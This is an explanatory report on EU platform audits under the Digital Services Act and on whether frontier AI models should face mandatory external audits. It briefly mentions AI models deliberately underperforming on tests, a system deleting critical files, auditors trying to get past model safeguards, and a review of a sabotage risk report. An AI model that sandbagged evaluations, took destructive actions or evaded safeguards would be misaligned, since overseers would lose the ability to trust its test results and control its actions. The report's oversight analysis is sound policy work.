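# Mandatory platform audits and optional external evaluation of general-purpose AI models

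## What the two EU laws require, and what an audit is

The European Union regulates the largest online platforms and the most capable AI models under two separate laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on very large platforms, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems and the general-purpose models that many of them run on, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk". Both laws require companies to look for large-scale harms their products could cause and to reduce them. The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but the AI Act does not require this of the providers of general-purpose AI models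 (the companies that offer them).

External evaluation of AI models in the EU is only partly optional. The AI Act does not generally require companies to use outside evaluators. But companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, dating from July 2025, must use external evaluators unless an exemption applies.

### The duties of very large platforms

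Article 34, the first in a chain of four DSA articles, requires a platform to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that come from the design of its service, its algorithms, or the way people use the service. The text from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires a new assessment at least once a year, and another before the platform launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, and harm to elections, public health or minors. A video service planning a new recommendation feed for teenagers would probably have to assess it before launch.

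Article 35 then requires the platform to act on what it has found. Its measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" (as reprinted by the compliance firm Prighter in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). They can include changing the service's design or its terms and conditions. Neither article sets a figure for acceptable risk, so the platform makes the first judgement about both the risk and the remedy.

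Article 37 requires the platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. As the text in Prighter shows, the audit covers the risk duties and every other obligation in the DSA's chapter on due diligence, plus any commitments the platform has made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Some of these obligations are close to clerical, such as publishing a transparency report on time, while others, such as those in Article 35, call for judgement about society at large. The same auditor has to deal with both kinds in the same report.

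The platform chooses and hires the auditor. The audit firm must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to selling none in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. It needs technical competence and proven expertise in risk management. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer questions, and refrain from influencing the audit.

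If the result is not fully positive, the auditor adds recommendations with a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report", which sets out what it will do. It may decline a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

Under Article 42, the platform must send the European Commission and the national regulator its risk assessment, its account of mitigation measures, the audit report and its reply to that report. It must also publish these documents within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential information from the public versions. Publication was a large part of the audits' purpose. In the explanatory text to its audit rules, the Commission promised a "step-change in the transparency and accountability" of platforms and a basis for the public to compare them.

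### What an auditor does

In a compliance audit, an independent auditor checks whether a company has met stated duties and gives an opinion. For example, the auditor might check whether a platform confirms receipt when a user reports illegal content, as the DSA requires. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. For example, testers might try to get a model to carry out a cyberattack in a simulated network. Unlike an audit, an evaluation does not need a duty to measure against, and its findings about the model may or may not be relevant to a legal duty.

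Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's statement gives to people who cannot inspect the company themselves. It has two standard levels, reasonable and limited. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires platform audits to provide "reasonable assurance", the higher level. It defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. (A delegated regulation is a binding set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a power in the main law.) Limited assurance, the lower level, has no role in the DSA scheme but is common in other audit work, such as reviews of companies' half-year accounts.

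Reasonable and limited assurance differ in the work the auditor does and in how the conclusion is worded. To give reasonable assurance that a platform met its duty to confirm receipt of user reports, an auditor might draw a representative sample of reports, trace each one through the platform's logs, test the software that sends the confirmations, and conclude that the platform complied. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview staff, review summary figures, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the platform failed to comply.

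How much evidence is enough depends on "audit risk", the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. The auditor has to analyse it for each duty before starting work, and the analysis has three parts:

- Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the duty, given the nature of the service and of the duty itself.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's own internal checks fail to prevent or catch a misstatement, meaning an error or omission in what it reports to the auditor.
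- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too.

Financial auditors often write audit risk as the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk (AR = IR × CR × DR). The Delegated Regulation does not impose this formula, but the formula shows how the three risks interact. Suppose inherent risk is 50%, the platform's controls would miss a problem 40% of the time, and the auditor wants to keep audit risk at 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. If the controls miss 80% of problems, the maximum drops to 12.5%, and the auditor has to test more. The formula works well for questions of fact, such as the share of users who got a confirmation, but less well for a duty like "reasonable" mitigation, where much of the uncertainty is about what the standard means and a bigger sample does not reduce it.

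The European Commission's rules also set minimum procedures. For every duty, the auditor must test and analyse the platform's internal controls and carry out "substantive analytical procedures", which means analysing information about the service to judge whether it complies. Direct tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms, are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. Doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, from outside sources such as Commission guidance, or from events during the audit. The auditor is entitled to the access needed for this work, including access to personal data, testing environments, staff and premises.

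Special instructions for the two risk articles require the auditor to do more than check that a procedure exists. For Article 34, the auditor must analyse how the platform identified its risks, whether it identified and assessed them appropriately, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups the risks affect most. For Article 35, the auditor must analyse whether the platform's measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective, in part by comparing how it dealt with the risks before and after it introduced the measures.

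How strict an audit can be depends heavily on the "audit criteria" against which the auditor judges each duty. The auditor must base these criteria on information from the platform, including the platform's own compliance benchmarks. Facebook's benchmark for handling user complaints in a "timely" manner, for example, is 72 hours. Deloitte, which performs DSA audits, noted that the final rules had dropped any suggestion that auditors can or should replace management's criteria with their own. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a critical review from June 2025, argues instead that the DSA itself is the standard and that the platform's benchmarks can only supply metrics compatible with it. On this reading, an auditor who declines to interpret the law ends up checking the platform against the platform's own interpretation.

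For each duty the auditor can reach one of three conclusions, or decline to reach any. The first three examples here are invented and the last is real:

- **Positive:** the platform complied. It confirmed receipt of user reports promptly throughout the year.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not change the verdict. It met its own 72-hour target for complaints, and the auditor recommends a shorter one.
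- **Negative:** the platform did not comply. It launched a high-risk feature without assessing it first.
- **Disclaimer of opinion:** the auditor gives no conclusion and must explain why. EY gave none on Facebook's risk assessment and mitigation duties in the first round, citing the Commission's open investigations.

Strictly speaking, the verdict on a single duty is a "conclusion" and the overall verdict on all the legal obligations is an "opinion", though people use "opinion" for both. The overall opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative, and positive only if all of them are positive. A platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as a platform that fails twenty, so anyone comparing platforms has to read the conclusion on each duty.

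### The duties of AI model providers

The AI Act has close counterparts to DSA Articles 34 and 35. It has none to Article 37.

The relevant duties under the AI Act apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, ties it to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and to harm that can spread at scale to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the DSA, systemic risk instead comes from a service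 and the way people use it.

Article 55(1) gives the provider of such a model four duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

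Article 55 does not specify who should carry out the evaluation. The closest guidance is in Recital 114, which provides for evaluation "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They guide courts in reading the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 114 treats a provider's own staff and an outside team as alternatives, so a provider that did all its testing in-house could still comply with Article 55, provided the testing was good enough.

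The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory writes a safety and security framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept. Before release, it completes a full assessment and sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report covering the risks, the mitigations and any external evaluations. Most of this goes only to the regulator, and the public gets summaries only where publishing them is necessary to reduce risk. This also differs from the DSA, under which the audit report itself becomes public.

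Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but they may also use other adequate means. Signing it does not create a "presumption of conformity", under which a company that follows an official technical standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU's legislators signed on 8 July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" in its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It also removes the Commission's power to approve this Code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code adequately covers the duties in the Act. Breaking a promise in the Code is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act, but a signatory that drops external evaluation would have to show in some other way that its testing meets Article 55.

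The Omnibus changed very little else here. Articles 55 and 92 are unchanged, and Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate models itself, according to the European Commission's consolidated text. The delays in the Omnibus, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a different category that includes certain uses of AI in areas like biometrics and product safety. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them for only four months, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

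The AI Act requires a third-party assessment of some high-risk systems before they go on the market. For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the amended Act has the Commission entrust that assessment to an accredited testing body, which acts on the Commission's behalf while the provider pays. The legislators did not extend this requirement for outside assessment to general-purpose models.

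The two regimes also overlap. When a company builds an AI system into a very large platform, the Omnibus recitals make the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the starting point for assessing it. The European Commission's audit rules already discuss applications built on large language models, such as chat functions. An independent auditor can therefore examine a social network's chatbot every year as part of the platform, although the law does not require an audit of the underlying model.

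### The question

The EU's main experience of compulsory outside checks on how technology companies handle systemic risk comes from the three rounds of platform audits so far. Is that experience a reason for or against a similar duty for frontier models (the most capable AI models and those close to them), and who could credibly do the checks?

One position is that the law should require independent audits of frontier models, with rules that correct the faults of the platform audits. A second is that outside experts should test these models under the Code and negotiated arrangements, because the methods are too unsettled for a general legal mandate. A third is that the regulator should evaluate the models itself, using its own staff and experts it appoints, so that a company never chooses its own examiner.

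## What three rounds of platform audits have produced

Very large platforms have now gone through three DSA audits. The reports came out at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, though some of the 2026 reports have yet to appear.

### The first round, in late 2024

Nineteen services published audit reports in November and December 2024, totalling almost 3,000 pages according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Deloitte counted each sub-article of the DSA as one obligation, which gave 178. On average, 109 of these were out of scope for a given service, partly because some obligations fall on regulators and others, such as checking traders' identities, apply only to marketplaces. That leaves about 69 obligations per service.

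Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* attributes 17 of the 19 audits to three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Of the eight social media services, EY audited five (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

Sixteen of the 19 overall opinions were negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the conclusions on individual duties at 72% positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative in the first round. The analysis compares KPMG's own audits with its competitors'. The shares add up to 100%, so they exclude duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. With about 69 duties in scope, 11% is seven or eight negative conclusions for a typical service, which explains why almost no service got a clean overall opinion.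 Only Wikipedia's report had no negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

Most of the failures were in handling user reports and publishing transparency data. The table shows the share of negative conclusions for duties where KPMG has figures for both of the first two rounds. Some figures are approximate.

| Duty | Negative, first round | Negative, second round |
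|---|---|---|
| Process reports of illegal content promptly and carefully (Article 16(6)) | 36% | 14% |
| Publish figures on disputes and suspensions (24(1)) | 36% | 24% |
| Publish a report on content moderation (15(1)) | 31% | 22% |
| Publish figures on moderation staff and accuracy (42(2)) | 31% | 14% |
| Give users reasons for a restriction (17(1)) | 26% | 5% |
| Send those reasons to the Commission's database (24(5)) | 26% | 14% |
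| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design (25(1)) | 26% | 5% |
| Tell people who report content the decision and how to contest it (16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Tell users the outcome of their complaints (20(5)) | 15% | 24% |
| Suspend people who often file baseless reports (23(2)) | 15% | 25% |
| Give priority to "trusted flaggers", bodies with official status for reporting illegal content (22(1)) | 0% | 23% |

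Platforms may have done worst in the first round on the advertising repository, a public archive of the ads they have shown. KPMG puts negative conclusions on the article requiring it at roughly 63% "overall", but at 22% for the basic duty to keep a repository. It doesn't reconcile the two figures.

The duties to assess systemic risk (Article 34) and mitigate it (Article 35) came out much better. Within Article 34, paragraph 2 requires a service to consider how features such as its recommender system and its advertising influence its risks, and paragraph 3 is about keeping the supporting documents. These were the first-round results:

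| Service | Auditor | Conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| X | FTI Consulting | Negative on 34(2) and 35(1), no conclusion on 34(3) |
| Facebook, Instagram | EY | No opinion on risk assessment and mitigation |
| TikTok, AliExpress | KPMG | No opinion on risk assessment and mitigation |
| The other 14 services | Mostly EY, Deloitte and KPMG | Positive or positive with comments |

Auditors gave no opinion on four services, citing the Commission's investigations of all four over these same duties.

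Albert read all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly based their favourable conclusions on whether the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a mitigation, and had paperwork that broadly matched the Act's formal requirements. For example, KPMG (for AliExpress), Deloitte (for Booking.com) and EY (for Google Search) each recommended a clearer internal policy on when the platform must assess a risky feature before launch. They didn't say that any particular feature should already have been assessed, because that would have meant deciding what counts as a "critical impact" on risk.

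FTI went further with X, concluding that it had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect systemic risk. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, more borderline posts stay up but reach fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a mitigation, but FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up was also a source of risk. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations.

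### One audit, step by step

EY's first audit of YouTube is a fairly typical example of how auditors reached a favourable conclusion. EY worked under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the techniques it offers: inspecting records or code, watching a procedure, asking knowledgeable people, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure independently. For YouTube, EY relied heavily on inspection:

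1. **Risk scores.** EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasoning behind the probability and severity that YouTube had assigned to each risk. Holznagel found no sign that EY questioned the criteria or formed its own view of the risks.
2. **Manipulation of the service.** EY read the rationale in YouTube's risk assessment and concluded that YouTube had appropriately assessed how deliberate manipulation affects its risks.
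3. **Description of the recommender system.** EY inspected model documentation and code, and determined that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube describes in its public Transparency Center.
4. **User controls.** EY compared the recommender system's output before and after a change of settings, and concluded that the user's choice does influence the main parameters.
5. **Age.** EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorts minors from adults properly. It gave no method and no error rate.
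6. **Sensitive data in advertising.** EY noted that advertisers can choose only from an approved list of targeting options, none of which uses special categories of personal data such as health or political opinions.

EY also states in the report that it gives no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar disclaimers in the other EY audits, in KPMG's audit of TikTok and in Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. Readers can therefore conclude from the YouTube report that the settings have some effect, but they get no assurance about what the recommender system promotes or to whom.

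Tests of individual transactions could be very small. EY says it checked that Facebook confirms receipt of user reports by inspecting "a submission" through the reporting form and seeing that an automatic confirmation went out. Holznagel contrasts this with Germany's earlier law on social networks, under which testers sent a substantial number of reports and watched what the platforms did with them. EY's approach could also miss problems that outsiders had already spotted. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's option for a feed without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning the choice doesn't last, but EY's report did not raise this as a problem.

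All of this comes from the public versions of the reports. The confidential versions contain more detail on procedures, so some of the testing may have been more thorough than it looks.

### How auditors tested recommender systems

Solarova and colleagues made the most systematic study of these methods. They compared how auditors had handled three algorithm-related areas in four first-round reports (EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok). The areas were user control over recommendations, the ban on profiling-based advertising to minors, and the ban on targeting ads with sensitive data. Two of the researchers read each report in full. For each platform and area, the team then recorded the verification method, the evidence, any limitations the auditor admitted, and the conclusion.

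The auditors applied quite different tests to the same duties. On user control, EY compared outputs for YouTube, but for Facebook and Instagram it confirmed only that the option existed and was easy to reach. The Facebook and Instagram reports are almost identical on this point, although the services differ. KPMG wrote that it could not tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked sufficient evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

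The ban on profiling-based ads to minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. In Meta's case, EY accepted users' self-declared age as the test. Children can lie about their age, so this test gives very little indication of how many of them are in the adult group. Meta stopped showing any ads to users it had identified as minors, so those users no longer receive profiling-based ads.

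To assess the use of sensitive data in ad targeting, EY relied on the approved list at YouTube and, at Meta, on advertisers' contractual responsibility for the data they use. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocks ads containing forbidden keywords. None of these methods would show whether advertisers can target people by sensitive traits indirectly, for example by selecting permitted interests that correlate with an illness.

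The most worrying finding is that a platform's audit results may depend partly on how candid its auditor is. KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence and gave TikTok negative conclusions. EY faced comparable difficulties but described them less openly and gave positive conclusions. If this pattern holds more widely, ranking platforms by their negative conclusions could put them in the wrong order.

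Four reports are a weak basis for a general claim, though. The paper presents them as all the first-round reports from major social media platforms, but LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X had also published theirs, and X's was the most critical of all. The researchers also favour an alternative, "algorithmic auditing", in which testers set up simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them, and they acknowledge that their outlook may lead them to emphasise technical shortcomings.

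*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) looked at a different mix of services and also found large differences in method. Snapchat's auditor sampled recommender systems from an inventory and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies. Pinterest's auditor examined documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters. FTI had planned "substantive testing" at X but could not do it for lack of the necessary audit resources, so even the toughest first-round audit was incomplete. Chapman rates the before-and-after comparison at YouTube as the most robust of these approaches. Solarova and colleagues are less impressed because EY did not measure how much the settings change, but both judgments can be right.

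The DSA requires the choice of recommender system to be "directly and easily accessible", which the platforms also defined differently. Pinterest defined it as a pop-up and one click, and Snap as tools available to all users. TikTok's definition is blacked out in the public report.

### The second round, in late 2025

By the second round, 25 services had to undergo an audit, and 23 published reports. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published one by December 2025. Of the 23 reports, 19 contained a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, another pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

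The share of positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement. Some of it probably is, since many of the first-round failures were things a company can fix in a year, such as a missing category in a transparency report. But the shares still exclude duties without a conclusion, and four of the services were new. Wikipedia had one of the biggest swings, from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, but this may partly reflect how the conclusions were counted. Its auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG then applied each opinion to every duty in the article, so a single failure can count several times.

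More services processed user reports properly, but auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on telling people what had been decided and how to contest it, up from 15%. Negative conclusions on trusted flaggers rose from none to 23%. Many audit reports don't consistently specify how the auditor tested each duty, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in negative conclusions comes from worse behaviour and how much from closer testing.

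Audits of the recommender-system duties reached no negative conclusions, down from 13% to 25% in the first round, depending on the duty. These duties require platforms to explain the system and offer a choice, so a platform can meet them even if its feed does harm. KPMG still found that many services give too little detail on how they weight parameters. No service had internal controls good enough for the auditor to rely on them alone.

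Conclusions on the risk duties were as follows:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks (34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider specific factors (34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Each row covers 22 or 23 services, so 5% is one service and 9% is two. Roughly three quarters of services passed, as in the first round, and four had no conclusion. In the first year, auditors often complained that a platform had no formal process for assessing risk. In the second, most platforms had one, and auditors asked for better records of how platforms assess new products and for measurable controls for each mitigation.

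Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only AliExpress and X changed auditors, according to Albert, so EY, Deloitte and KPMG kept at least 16 of the 19 as clients. X replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusions on duties under investigation.

### The third round, in late 2026

The third round has no totals yet. On 1 December, Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some documents were still to come.

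The scope of the audits has grown since 2025. Platforms that have signed the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation must now have their commitments under it audited, and new rules on giving researchers access to data also apply. Auditors also have a firmer basis for assessing child safety, because the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Under these guidelines, asking users to state their age is no longer enough. The guidelines are not binding, but most companies now compare their practices with them.

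Pornhub's audit is the clearest example so far of an auditor contradicting a client on substance. After being rated non-compliant on protecting minors the previous year, the company again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant for the second year in a row.

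The companies' own risk assessments now discuss generative AI throughout. X acknowledged that AI features can make it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but mostly treated such images as content made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. A check of the paperwork would probably miss an omission like this, because the document does mention the risk.

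### What the reports brought to light

The audits did produce information that outsiders could not get before, including how companies interpret the law. Besides Facebook's 72-hour target for complaints, Holznagel points to its rule for users who repeatedly post clearly illegal content. Facebook acts after seven violations in a year and then blocks the user for 24 hours in the region concerned, which Holznagel calls surprisingly lenient. The report also shows that Facebook had not defined "without undue delay" for handling trusted flaggers' notices. A regulator or campaign group can now dispute these numbers.

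Auditors also documented many ordinary failures. In the second round, they found confirmations of receipt that came late or never, and reporting forms that were hard to use without an account. Some platforms sent duplicate records to the Commission's database or left records out. Auditors also found problems with a more serious duty, which is to alert the police when a platform suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. These problems included significant delays, manual sorting that slowed the response, and keyword lists too narrow to detect some threats.

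Some of these problems have since become rarer. For instance, nearly all services now get favourable audit conclusions on keeping an advertising repository. The audits may have helped, but the Commission was pressing services hard on advertising in the same period, and the published record is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Audit conclusions and the Commission's findings

The Commission has now acted against enough platforms to allow a rough comparison. The comparison matters most for the risk duties, which according to KPMG were the most common subject of the 58 formal requests for information the Commission had sent by January 2026. In the table, "preliminary" means the Commission has set out its case and the company can still reply.

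| Service | Commission's finding | Auditor's earlier conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025, over advertising transparency, researcher access to data and the verification badge | No opinion in the second round (BDO) |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine, July 2026, over assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | No opinion in the first round (KPMG) |
| Temu | €200 million fine, 2026, over its risk assessment | No published report by December 2025 |
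| TikTok | Preliminary breaches, 2026, over addictive design, minors' accounts and the For You feed | No opinion on risk or on protecting minors in the first round (KPMG) |
| Facebook, Instagram | Preliminary breaches, 2026, over under-13s, addictive design and scam ads | No opinion on risk in the first round (EY) |
| Pornhub | Preliminary breach, 2026, over access by minors | Negative on protecting minors in the second round, and again in the third (FTI) |
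| Stripchat | Preliminary breach, 2026, over access by minors | Positive on every duty in the second round |

In most of these cases the auditor gave no opinion, largely because auditors withhold their opinion when the Commission is investigating, and the Commission rarely makes a finding without investigating first. The comparison therefore includes very few cases that test whether auditors' judgments are correct. Pornhub's auditor flagged the problem, while Stripchat's either missed it or did not consider it a problem.

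The contrast between those two is striking because the Commission made similar criticisms of both. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a summary for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission criticised both sites for letting visitors in on their own word that they were adults, for using content warnings and blurred pages that did little to keep children out, and for their risk assessments. Stripchat can still contest this, and auditors in the second round did not have the July 2025 guidelines as an established benchmark. Even so, the only service with a perfect result was among the first against which the Commission made preliminary findings on child safety.

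The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, days after the second-round reports. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* identifies this as the Commission's first fine under the DSA. The fine concerned transparency duties that the Commission had been investigating since 2023, so BDO had given no conclusion on them. It did not cover the systemic-risk duties on which FTI reached negative conclusions. The Commission was still investigating those duties when it imposed the fine.

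The AliExpress fine is the largest under the DSA so far and bears directly on Articles 34 and 35. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites failures both in assessing the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products and in reducing it. Among these failures, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported, AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. An auditor with access to staffing figures and review queues could have tested that without any special theory of systemic risk. Temu's failure was also basic, because its risk assessment drew on general information about e-commerce and did not examine Temu's own service, including whether its recommender system amplified illegal products. Corder (2026), writing for the Associated Press, gives the amount of Temu's fine.

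*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) sets out the Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok of November 2026, made under Articles 34 and 35. The Commission is concerned that the For You feed keeps recommending similar videos to people who have watched content about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments, but that the Commission considers that it did not analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards. An auditor who checked only whether those risks were listed would pass TikTok on this point.

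The gaps in Facebook's first audit went beyond systemic risk. EY also gave no opinion on several duties about user reports and complaints, even though this area accounted for many of the failures auditors found at other platforms. Meta later made commitments to the European Commission on the same subjects, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

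The newest case, dated 3 December 2026, concerns scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports billions of views of deceptive ads in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, which then stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual risk assessments, and the Commission's preliminary view is that Meta failed to learn from experience. The Commission cites evidence including outside sources, internal responses, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It does not mention the audit reports, but it doesn't present the list as complete.

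## The case for mandatory audits of frontier models

Supporters of mandatory audits for frontier models can accept most of the criticism of the platform audits. They see the company-written benchmarks, thin testing and missing opinions on systemic risk as problems lawmakers can fix by writing the duty better, rather than as reasons to drop it. The DSA duty also covered companies that would probably never have volunteered for an audit. X had to hire an auditor, whose report was the harshest of the first round.

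### Why supporters want a legal duty

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from the secrecy of safety evidence. When a company claims that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, most of the evidence is internal, such as test results, records of how the safeguards performed, and versions of the model the public never sees. They argue that publishing more cannot solve this, because companies have good reasons to keep some of it confidential. For example, a detailed description of a safeguard can help people get round it. They expect the problem to grow as companies keep some dangerous systems for internal use and as models become able to do badly on tests deliberately. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only the access that ordinary users have. Those with more usually got it through private contracts, and developers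 could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A company that volunteers for an audit takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. The fee is probably the smallest. The audit may delay a launch, or a critical report may send customers to a competitor that has published nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part, responsible ones will be at a disadvantage and the public will remain exposed to the weakest companies. Competition also puts pressure on a company's own safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Requiring audits of all large developers would spread the burdens evenly. An outside auditor should also be harder to rush than an employee, though less so if the company picks and pays that auditor.

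Supporters also argue that there will be too few qualified auditors until the law creates demand for them. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, expect a mandate to give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market, which would expand capacity and lower prices. Fathom, a US organisation that promotes independent verification, expects a federal bill to build a competitive market of verifiers. Experience under the DSA partly supports these expectations. Platforms found auditors, but mostly the same three accounting firms, and FTI lacked the resources for its planned tests of X. A legal duty can therefore produce auditors quickly, but they may lack the right skills, and the skills to test a frontier model are scarcer than those to check a log of user reports.

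### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed design for such audits, although in their summary they call for stronger incentives to adopt auditing and don't press for it to be mandatory. They propose auditing companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, mainly those that don't release their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Auditors would check each company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

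The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a system deleting critical files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not be designed for slower social changes, such as people losing skills as they hand more work to AI.

Auditors would have to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one part can still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while the company's staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. The company might give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of an agent that carries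 out a long chain of steps. Or the public product might be secure while the model weights are badly protected, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards. To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's decision-making and computing hardware as well as its models. DSA audits are vulnerable to the same error because they assess each duty separately.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

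An audit of a whole company could take weeks or years, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can see |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents |
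| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also some of the model's internal data, usage logs, and records of decisions and computing use; staff from across the company |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and any system or decision of concern |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, training data and hardware, with unannounced inspections |

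At **AAL-1**, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try to get past the safeguards, read documents and interview a few key people. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. They might conclude that three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But they mostly trust the company's statements, and they would miss capabilities that only skilled testers can elicit, practices that differ from the documents, and anything the company deliberately hides. Brundage and colleagues count the independent evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

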